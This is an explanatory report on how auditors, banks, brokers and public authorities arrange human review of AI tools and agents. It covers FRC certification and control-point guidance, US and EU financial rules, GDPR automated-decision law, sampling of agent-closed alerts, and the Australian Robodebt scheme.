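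Before full certification, a firm may release the tool to a few teams. Because training and prompts may still be unfinished, these teams often carry out the full normal procedure alongside the AI-enabled one, so that the audit does not depend on an unproven tool. The firm can also compare the two sets of results, as KPMG did in its FTSE 250 pilot, but the comparison will not reveal a false sale that both the tool and the staff missed.

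Approval can go out of date. The FRC gives five reasons why a firm might recertify a tool:

- an update materially changes its performance
- the firm wants to put it to a materially different use
- users notice problems with its performance
- auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies change
- a set amount of time has passed

Updates are especially hard to manage when a vendor controls them, and the FRC advises firms to monitor updates and control whether and how they reach audit teams.

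The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covers how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify automated tools. All six firms tested tools before releasing them, though some had no formal written policy. Most applied the same process regardless of a tool's risk. Some exempted tools that only a few teams used, and some had older tools that had never been formally certified. Only two stated a tool's limitations in their certification templates, while the others said they covered these in training and guidance.

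Recertification depended mostly on the person in charge of a tool noticing that something had changed. Two firms required that person to confirm each year whether there had been significant changes or problems, and one required recertification at least every three years. The person in charge would probably know about a planned upgrade but might not notice a gradual decline in results across hundreds of audits.

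None of the six firms formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. They mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences. KPMG executive Jefferis replied that quantifying the impact was a "subjective matter" and that the firm carefully monitored adoption, according to a *Financial Times* report reposted by the accountancy site caalley. She has a point, since there is no agreed measure of audit quality and inspectors see only a few audits. But firms can measure narrower things, such as how often reviewers correct a tool's output or how often a parallel test finds something the tool missed. Adoption figures cannot replace these measures, because many teams may use a tool that works badly.

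The evidence for the review dates from 2024, when the six firms used generative AI for chatbots and similar help, not for audit tests. They were already planning extra certification steps for AI. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, although inspectors saw only limited use of it in the past year's audits. The FRC expected agents to emerge in audits "in the near future", a more cautious picture than the firms' own announcements give. It also plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI. Until that review is published, outsiders have little evidence of whether certification has kept up with these new uses.

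### Who reviews, and where the agent stops

The FRC uses "review" for checking a tool's final output and "oversight" for checking or authorising an agent's steps as it works. A competent reviewer is someone who can recognise the faults that a particular tool is likely to produce in a particular use. General audit and accounting knowledge may be enough, but some work needs a specialist, and knowledge of the company often helps. For example, a trainee who joined the audit last week can check a summary line by line against the board minutes, but may not realise that a customer mentioned once in passing accounts for a fifth of the company's sales.

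The reviewer may also need to form an independent view and compare some or all of the output with it. For a summary, this can mean reading the source. If a tool has listed the risks of material misstatement, the auditor can draw up a separate list. The FRC does not specify whether to do this before or after seeing the tool's output. Doing it first makes sense when the likely fault is an omission or a doubtful judgement, because the tool's list does not show what is missing and may influence the reviewer's thinking. The order matters much less for a shipping date, which the reviewer can check directly against the record.

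Late review is already a problem in ordinary audits. The FRC lists several causes of poor audit work, including senior reviewers and specialists getting involved too late and senior staff being too close to the detail to stand back. An AI agent that completes a week's testing overnight could make late review a bigger problem if everyone waits for the finished workpaper.

Control points are meant to involve a person earlier. An agent might stop when an intermediate result is ready, when its next step needs permission, or after a certain amount of time or work. The FRC advises firms to choose the points based on which faults are likely, what testing has revealed, how much a human check would help, and how much damage an unnoticed error could do. An agent testing sixty sales could reasonably stop after planning the test, after the first ten sales, and before it sends anything to a customer or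 a bank. Checking the plan takes a few minutes and can prevent sixty wrong results. Stopping after every sale would amount to manual testing again, and the auditor would probably start approving the steps out of habit.

The FRC lists human decisions at control points among the sources of deficient output, because an auditor who misunderstands the task, lacks technical knowledge or trusts the agent too readily may misdirect it.

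### From a folder of contracts to a signed opinion

The FRC's contract example shows how the defences work together when nobody checks every decision the tool makes. Suppose the manufacturer has 400 sales contracts, and the auditor wants to test those most likely to have caused mistakes in revenue.

Much of the human work takes place before the audit. Accounting specialists help choose which contract terms signal risk and how many points each carries. Suppose a refund clause scores 30, a very long contract scores 20, and doubt about whether the company has made one promise or several scores up to 40. Any contract with at least 60 points would go into the sample. The firm's testers try each prompt separately, using contracts from different industries that word similar terms differently. They include some deliberately ambiguous contracts to check whether the tool refers these to a person. They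 then test the whole tool.

On the audit itself, the team first checks that the company, its revenue and its contracts meet the firm's criteria for using the tool. It then uploads the 400 contracts, and the tool extracts the relevant terms, evaluates those that need judgement and adds up the points. The process has no fixed control point, and the tool stops for a human decision only when the model's output indicates uncertainty about how to extract or evaluate something. This is the weakest part of the design, because the FRC warns that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and a misreading that sounds confident will not trigger a stop.

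Suppose 35 contracts reach 60 points. The auditor does not have to check the scoring of these or the other 365, but must consider whether the selection fits what the team knows about the company. If the manufacturer started selling machines with long service agreements this year and none of those contracts is in the sample, something has probably gone wrong with the selection.

The auditor then tests the 35 contracts. The tool shows which terms contributed to each score, so the auditor can check, for example, whether the company has allowed for refunds where a contract promises them. The auditor also has to watch for signs that the unselected contracts are riskier than expected. If several of the 35 contain an unusual payment term that the tool overlooked, some of the other 365 may contain it too.

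The team records that it used an AI-enabled tool, why the tool was suitable, which contracts it selected and why, and what testing the team did. A senior colleague reviews the work. Before signing the audit opinion, the engagement partner considers the results together with the other evidence on revenue.

The imaginary firm works out how good the tool has to be from the assurance it needs about revenue. Its other tests provide some of that assurance, and the contract test has to supply the rest. How much the contract test supplies depends on how well the tool picks out risky contracts and how thoroughly the auditor tests them. The quality of the selection depends on the choice and weighting of the risk terms, how accurately the model finds and evaluates them, and the threshold.

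The threshold is the easiest of these to change. A very long contract with a refund clause and 20 points of doubt about its promises scores 70. If the model misses the refund clause, the score drops to 40 and the contract falls out of the sample. Lowering the threshold to 40 would bring it back, along with many harmless contracts. The firm can compensate for a less accurate model by lowering the threshold, but its auditors then have to test more contracts.

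Nobody checks the scores contract by contract, so the FRC considers performance in certification tests a good proxy for performance in use. That is reasonable if the company's contracts resemble those in the tests. Otherwise, the check relies heavily on the auditor's general sense of whether the selection looks right.

### Accepting more faults for a lower audit risk

The FRC says a firm may accept a higher risk of faulty output from an AI-enabled test if the test, when working properly, would reduce audit risk by much more than the alternatives. Even then, the expected audit risk, allowing for faults, must be lower than with the other tests.

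A simple calculation shows why this can be true. Suppose 13 of the manufacturer's 20,000 recorded sales are false, each for £40,000, so that together they exceed the £500,000 materiality level. An auditor who tests sixty sales at random has only about a 4% chance of selecting even one of them:

1 − (1 − 60/20,000)¹³ ≈ 0.04

A tool that examines every sale but misses 30% of the false ones would flag about nine of the 13 on average. Its test is far more likely to expose the fraud, even though few partners would accept a trainee who missed three false sales in ten. Auditors still have to follow up the tool's flags, and if it also flags 1% of genuine sales, they will have about 200 false alarms to clear.

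The result depends on the assumptions. The tool's misses may not be independent, because whoever invented the sales probably forged all the documents in the same way. If the tool accepts one forgery, it may accept all 13. Auditors also do not have to choose sales at random. If all the false sales fall in the last week of December, an auditor who closely tests every large sale from that week will reach all of them. Replacing that work with a tool that misses 30% could raise audit risk, even though the tool covers far more sales. A fair comparison is between the tool and the best test the firm would otherwise have done.

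The FRC's principle is therefore sound, but firms will struggle to show that they meet the condition. The FRC says in the same guidance that it may be impossible to compare the persuasiveness of AI-enabled and traditional tests quantitatively. A firm then has to judge whether overall risk has fallen without measuring it, and the savings from using the tool give it a reason to conclude that it has.

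The argument that an AI tool lowers overall risk is much easier to accept when the tool adds to existing tests. If the tool then misses a false sale, the audit is no worse than before, provided the auditors do not relax their other checks because the tool found nothing. When the tool replaces a test, a firm could run both for a time and record what each finds. Without that comparison, the claim of lower overall risk is only an opinion.

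### What goes in the audit file

The FRC (2025) published its first AI guidance, which deals largely with documentation, in June 2025 together with the review of certification. The FRC wants firms to keep a central record of what a tool does, when it is suitable, how the firm developed it, why the firm believes it works and what training is available. For a tool used in audit procedures, the audit file should contain a short description, the version, the data or prompts the team entered, any changes to the settings, the reasons for using it and what the team did with the output. The more audits use a tool, the more of this information can stay in the central record.

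The documentation requirements are flexible. A team does not have to record a tool's version if the firm's software allows access only to the latest approved one. If a vendor updates a tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it ensures the tool remains suitable. If an auditor uses a language model for research but checks every result against the cited source, the team may need to document less about the model. The FRC worries about too much documentation as well as too little, because documentation takes time away from the audit.

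Its worked example shows why the reasons behind a tool's output matter. An imaginary firm audits a retailer with a tool that looks for unusual journal entries. The firm also applies fixed rules, because an entry that the retailer regularly posts to the wrong kind of account would not look unusual. The tool also has to show which features made an entry stand out.

In this audit, the tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description at that time. The team finds that the values are correct, but the firm's methodology also requires it to understand why the tool flagged them. The team realises that the other journals with the same description, which the tool did not flag, may be the anomalies. It investigates them and finds that they record genuine transactions but have the wrong description. It documents why it believes the problem is limited to these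 journals.

A reviewer who only cleared the flagged items would have missed this. The example offers a practical way to look for errors where a tool has found nothing, but it depends on a good enough explanation. For some models, the FRC accepts approximate explanations of which inputs influenced the result. These do not describe the model's actual processing, so the team may follow an explanation that is plausible but wrong.

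### Criticism from the profession

Accountants have mostly welcomed the 2026 guidance, with reservations about what it leaves out. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, complains that the material on automation bias is "buried in just a single paragraph". This is a little unfair, since the FRC also mentions the problem briefly in connection with review, oversight and decisions at control points. But the FRC tells firms to teach strategies for avoiding automation bias without describing any, so Clark is right that the treatment is thin compared with the detail on system design.

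Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, including what firms should ask them, because most AI tools in audit, he says, are features added to products that firms already use. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, points out that smaller firms rely heavily on outside providers and lack the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the guidance assumes. This gap is serious because certification depends on those specialists. Smaller firms also did worse in the FRC's latest inspections. At the six largest firms, 83% of audits needed no more than limited improvements, compared with 46% at the other firms that audit listed companies, banks and insurers, though the second figure comes from only 13 audits.

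Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM, who was part of the working group, told ICAEW that some readers found the guidance dense, and recommended that frontline auditors focus on the two worked examples. He also defended its acceptance of imperfect tools, arguing that no firm can guarantee a generative tool will give the right output every time because the possible inputs are too varied. He said a firm that needs to analyse data should build a more rules-based tool alongside the generative one.

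Audited companies worry about how auditors' AI tools might use, store or expose their data. Compliance Week's *U.K. regulator urges auditors to explain AI use in audits* describes these fears alongside a broad welcome for the 2025 guidance. The 2026 guidance does not address them, because the FRC limited it to audit quality and left out cybersecurity and data risks.

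## Human review rules for banks, brokers and lenders

No single person at a bank answers for the thousands of decisions its models influence every day, such as which payments to investigate and which loan applications to refuse, in the way that a named partner answers for a whole audit file. Banks, brokers and lenders also face several sets of rules. American bank supervisors look mainly at how a bank tests and controls its models, and the brokers' regulator looks at how a firm supervises its business. The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, while European data protection law protects the person a decision affects.

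Suppose a small furniture importer in the United States deposits $9,500 in cash eleven times in two weeks, then sends most of the money abroad. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a run of deposits just below that figure may be an attempt to avoid the report. The bank's monitoring model flags the account. The importer may be laundering money, or may have made many cash sales at a trade fair. Whether a person has to review the case depends on what the bank does next and in which jurisdiction.

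### American guidance on models and agents

American banks used to follow SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which banks cite as SR 26-2. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the old guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

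The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition covers a program that estimates how unusual an importer's deposits are for a business of its type, but not one that flags every cash deposit between $9,000 and $10,000, because that is a fixed rule.

The main human safeguard in SR 26-2 is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by objective experts. They need enough knowledge to find the model's weaknesses, enough independence to judge it fairly, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They normally validate the model before its first use by examining its design and comparing its output with actual outcomes. The bank then monitors whether the model still performs as expected. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the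 agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The experts challenge the model, but nobody has to check each score it produces. This works quite well for a credit model because the bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid. It works less well for a model that detects money laundering, because the bank learns what its analysts thought of flagged accounts but may never find out that the model passed a launderer's account.

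SR 26-2 is also much weaker than a rule. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-moving. It therefore covers the statistical model that flags the importer but not an AI agent that investigates the flag, and a bank has to work out suitable controls for generative and agentic systems from its general risk management.

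American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the omission reflects the speed of the technology and does not excuse banks from governing it. It also describes a shift in emphasis from the risk of using bad models to the risk of not using models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, said the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. A month later, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC observed that banks might extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions" but warned that methods for validating such systems were still evolving.

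On 4 November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap by giving its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. It calls these systems "super intelligence", the term the US government now uses for AI in general. The framework's central idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

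Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains two kinds of human control in the framework. A human in the loop, a narrower term here than in the FRC's usage, reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. In the importer's case, an analyst might have to approve any restriction on the account, or might watch an agent work through the alert queue and stop it if something looked wrong. If the agent closes several hundred alerts an hour, the analyst has little practical ability to intervene, despite having the authority.

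The framework describes what examiners may ask about but sets no standards for banks. State supervisors have taken a similar approach. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, many far too small for SR 26-2.

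*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress for firmer rules, whereas federal agencies left agents out of their guidance. In Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat says that recent policies make it harder for examiners to criticise banks and could obstruct oversight of AI risks. This objection is serious because a system that relies on examiners' questions instead of rules needs examiners who can act on the answers.

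### Brokers, and a comparison with Hong Kong

American brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that can discipline its members. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, and it created no new duties. The most important of these rules is Rule 3110, which requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. Under that rule, a registered principal, who is a licensed supervisor, reviews the firm's transactions, but the firm can concentrate the review on the riskier ones.

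FINRA's annual oversight reports have become more specific. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reads the 2026 report as expecting at least some human oversight, modified quality-control testing, or both. On that reading, a firm could argue that good testing replaces some human review. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the practices FINRA describes, including keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors and bias. The logs and version records let a supervisor reconstruct a mistake months later, even if the vendor has since replaced the model.

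FINRA is more concerned about AI agents than about chatbots. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent or predictable than ordinary supervision assumes. FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, logging their activity in detail and making clear who can shut them down. FINRA's oversight report for 2027 came out on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

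Keeping an agent out of the payment system is a stronger safeguard than asking a person to approve its payments, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer who may be tired or busy. But it also rules out many of the uses that make agents attractive to brokers. FINRA offers these practices as suggestions, so a firm that gives an agent more access has not automatically broken a rule, though it would need to explain convincingly how it supervises the agent if an examiner asked.

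The Hong Kong Monetary Authority is more direct about when a person should be involved. In a 2024 circular on consumer protection, it told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of deploying customer-facing generative AI. It also wanted banks to let customers opt out and ask for a person where practicable. Tying human review to a bank's experience with a system gives the bank a reason to collect evidence of how well the system works. But the early stage has no fixed end, so a bank under pressure to cut costs may decide that it is over.

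### What the EU AI Act covers, and what it leaves out

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, mostly according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses covers less of finance than many people assume.

| Use of AI | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score | High-risk |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | High-risk |
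| Assessing a company's creditworthiness | Not listed |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excluded from the credit-scoring entry |
| Flagging suspected money laundering at a bank | Not listed |
| Administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities | Outside the law-enforcement category, according to the Act's preamble |
| Testing a company's accounts in an audit | Not listed |

The list of high-risk systems does not include audit tools. An audit firm could use AI to test a bank's accounts without triggering the duties for high-risk systems, but those duties would apply if it used AI to evaluate its trainees' performance, because the list covers the evaluation of workers.

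The treatment of tax authorities follows from a distinction between administrative work and criminal law enforcement. According to the preamble, lawmakers did not intend the law-enforcement category to cover systems built for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities. Nor did they intend it to cover systems built for administrative analysis under money-laundering law by financial intelligence units, the public bodies that receive banks' reports of suspicious activity. The distinction is hard to justify by its effect on people, because a wrongful tax penalty can do as much harm as a refused loan. A better defence is that people already have the right to appeal tax decisions, although an appeal can only correct a mistake after the authority has made it.

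For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
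- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The lender that uses the system must in turn, under Article 26, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A lender could meet these duties without having anyone approve each credit score. Article 14 generally forbids users of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick faces out of a crowd, from acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, but lawmakers set no comparable requirement for credit scoring. For lenders, the article mostly concerns the ability to intervene, and a loan officer may have every ability it lists but rarely use them.

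The EU's high-risk duties for credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a European who wants a person to review a loan refusal has to rely mainly on data protection law.

### When a person who follows a score has decided nothing

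Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An online loan refusal is a standard example. Firms can still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

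Because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a lender could try to avoid it by having an employee click "refuse" whenever the computer recommends it, then claiming that a human made the decision. European data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines issued before the GDPR took effect in 2018. They said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

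The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a harder case in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

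The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, the woman could demand an explanation from a lender that did not know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would have no duties to her under Article 22.

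The judgment makes it risky for a lender to treat a clerk's click as human review, but it doesn't specify how independent the reviewer must be. If a lender's staff refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, they may be following the score blindly, or they may have studied each application and found that the score was usually right. The percentage alone doesn't show which. It would help to know whether the staff saw information that the score left out, how long they spent on each case, and whether anyone has been challenged for overruling the score. Much the same question arises under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement".

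A person who reconsiders a refusal also needs to know how it came about. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes an experiment with credit data in which a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lender's threshold. Someone with only the updated model could neither reproduce nor explain the original refusal. Han argues that approval becomes "performative" when the person giving it cannot follow the reasoning or reconstruct the result. An employee handling the appeal could still assess the application afresh, and for most applicants a correct new decision matters more than an explanation of the old one. But the lender would not learn whether it had wrongly refused others for the same reason.

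In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but applicants have no general federal right to have a person reconsider the decision.

### One alert, from the flag to the report

The furniture importer's alert could pass through several stages. In the first, the monitoring model compares the eleven deposits with the account's history and gives them a high risk score. Under SR 26-2, independent experts should have tested the model, but no person has to approve this flag.

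An analyst then opens the alert and checks what the importer told the bank about its business and whether it made similar deposits last year. Banks want to automate this step most. Han distinguishes four levels of delegation that fit it well. An agent could gather the records, recommend closing or escalating the alert, close or escalate it once an analyst approves, or do everything alone. No general American rule requires a person to read every alert. But the bank must have a money-laundering programme with internal controls, training, independent testing and at least one named individual in charge of day-to-day compliance. If the bank lets an agent close alerts, that individual will have to explain why to examiners.

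If the deposits still look odd, the analyst escalates the case to an investigator, who may ask the importer for invoices or trace where the money went. The bank must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, if the transactions involve $5,000 or more and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve crime or are designed to evade reporting rules. It generally has 30 days from first detecting the facts that may justify a report, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. Management must also tell the board about reports the bank files.

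The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the banking agencies said in October 2025 that banks need not document why they decided against filing a suspicious activity report. This spares analysts from writing up thousands of harmless cases. But if an AI agent wrongly clears a customer, there may be no record of its reasoning unless the bank chose to keep one. Banks that let agents close alerts therefore have a strong reason to log those decisions anyway.

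British law requires a human decision more explicitly. Employees who suspect money laundering report it to their firm's nominated officer, who decides whether to pass the suspicion on to the National Crime Agency. An officer who has reasonable grounds for suspicion and fails to report it can go to prison. An AI agent may draft the report, but the officer needs to understand the case well enough to defend the decision in court.

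After filing a suspicious activity report, a bank may restrict or close the customer's account. From July 2027, a new EU anti-money-laundering regulation will require meaningful human intervention when a firm uses automated processing, including AI, to decide whether to take on, refuse or keep a customer, or how closely to check one. The customer will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

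That exception exists because banks on both sides of the Atlantic must keep such reports secret from the customer, who might otherwise hide the money. Secrecy removes a safeguard that refused borrowers have, because the importer cannot explain that the deposits came from a trade fair if it doesn't know the bank has reported them. Unless the investigator asked about the deposits in the ordinary course of business, only people inside the bank can catch a false accusation before it reaches the authorities. The case for having a person read the file is therefore stronger here than for a loan refusal, even though the AI Act treats only the credit score as high-risk.

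### Whether every alert needs an analyst

Banks complain that most alerts turn out to be harmless. Suppose a bank's models produce 10,000 alerts a month and each takes an analyst half an hour. That is 5,000 hours of work, enough for about 33 full-time analysts. If 9,500 of the alerts are harmless, analysts spend nearly all of that time on innocent customers while the few serious cases wait in the queue. Analysts who close harmless alerts all day may also start closing alerts out of habit.

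The OCC tells its examiners that AI can improve the detection of financial crime and free skilled staff for more valuable work. None of the American guidance requires a person to review every alert. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) draws on interviews with twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators. They treated accuracy and compliance as non-negotiable and put cost and speed second. People tend to give responsible answers in interviews, though, and firms may set different priorities when they budget.

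Supervisors say the right amount of review depends on what happens if the system is wrong. Morrison Foerster notes that under the OCC's framework AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, so a bank that misses a reportable case cannot blame its AI agent. FINRA adds that an agent's errors can compound and be hard to trace. As with an audit agent, a single blind spot, such as one for small cash deposits, can affect every similar alert until someone notices.

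Sampling gives banks a way to notice without reading everything. Suppose an agent closes 9,000 of the 10,000 alerts and is wrong about 18 of them. If analysts fully reinvestigate 1,500 of the closed alerts, chosen at random, and recognise every mistake they come across, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one:

1 − (1 − 1,500/9,000)¹⁸ ≈ 0.96

The bank saves 3,750 hours a month and still learns that its agent makes mistakes. On average, though, the sample contains only three of the 18 wrongly closed alerts. The other 15 stay closed unless the bank works out what the three have in common and searches for more. A bank that uses sampling only to measure quality, and never does that search, saves money by leaving those alerts closed.

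Sampling is also a poor fit for the 1,000 alerts that the agent did not close. These alerts may lead to a secret report or a closed account, and a low average error rate does not help a customer whose case the bank gets wrong. The cases are few enough for people to investigate each one properly, particularly if analysts no longer spend their days on the other 9,000.

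## Human review in public enforcement

A bank that reports the furniture importer's deposits only passes on a suspicion. If a public authority then opens a case, it can impose a penalty and sometimes take money directly from a person's wages or tax refund.

Legal systems therefore give the accused protections that lawyers call due process. The authority must explain what it alleges and why, give the person a fair chance to answer, and allow an appeal to someone independent. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to offer a hearing before cutting off a person's welfare benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge called it "fundamental" that a debt has a proper basis in law before the state asserts it against a citizen.

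Due process is a reason to have humans make enforcement decisions, though it hardly arises in an audit. People accused of breaking the rules have a right to a hearing, which is only a formality unless somebody reads their answer, understands it and has the power to change the outcome. A more accurate system does not remove the duty to provide this, because the one person in a thousand whom it wrongly accuses has the same right as everyone else. Accuracy still matters a great deal because many people never reply to an official letter, let alone appeal.

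### Choosing, investigating and penalising

An authority can use AI to choose whom to examine, to build a case or to decide the penalty. Suppose a securities regulator's model compares thousands of companies and flags a manufacturer because it books an unusual share of its sales in the last week of December. The manufacturer has lost nothing so far, and the regulator may close the case after a brief review.

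Even a good model can produce mostly false flags when few people break the rules. If 1% of a million taxpayers cheat, a model that catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest taxpayers will produce 8,000 correct flags and 19,800 false ones. That is tolerable if each flag leads an official to open a file, but not if it triggers a tax bill. At the flagging stage, people need to decide what counts as suspicious and check which kinds of taxpayer or company the model tends to pick, but they do not need to deliberate over every name. They should also examine a random sample of unflagged cases, as with the alerts that a bank's agent closes.

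If the regulator investigates the manufacturer, an AI agent can search the company's emails and draft a timeline of the December sales. An investigator has to check each fact in the timeline against its source and look for contrary evidence, such as a message showing that a genuine delivery ran late. The investigator must also ask whether the evidence meets the legal test for the offence, and hear the company's explanation.

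Fraud depends on what somebody knew and intended. Deciding whether a company committed it, and what the company should pay, requires a person with legal authority who can give reasons and change their mind. For serious accusations, one official may not be enough. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wants to fine for fraud have a right to a jury. By contrast, a computer can send out Britain's standard £100 penalty for a late tax return, because it only has to check whether the return arrived on time, and a taxpayer with a reasonable excuse can appeal.

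### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes the method. A computer took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures did not match, the person had to explain the difference or owe a debt.

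The averaging was the main fault. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. If the employer's record gives only a total for the financial year, the computer spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The student then appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so the average could not show that the student owed anything.

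Before Robodebt, officials used the same tax data only as a starting point for manual review. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of a public inquiry into the scheme, describes how compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Robodebt removed this check. People received a letter and had to go online to prove the income figure wrong. If they failed, the computer raised a debt from their averaged income and could add a 10% penalty. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

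The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. The scheme reached back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that many debts would result from people not responding. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online phase, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this phase.

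The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) gives a reported error rate of 20%, or about 4,000 of the 20,000 weekly notices. That figure understates how many debts were invalid, because the government had no legal basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone, even if the person had been overpaid. Nobody knows how many people had been overpaid, because in most cases the department never obtained the pay records needed to check.

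The fault became public within months, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. In December 2016 the press began reporting many false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government departments, examined the scheme and was satisfied that its debts were "accurate decisions, based on the information which is available". The information available was the tax data, so the Ombudsman in effect approved the calculation without settling whether an average could prove a debt. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

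Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal saw the problem and cancelled debts based on averaged income. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so outsiders could not easily see the pattern. Government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. The department ended the practice only in November 2019, after two court challenges that year and advice from the Solicitor-General.

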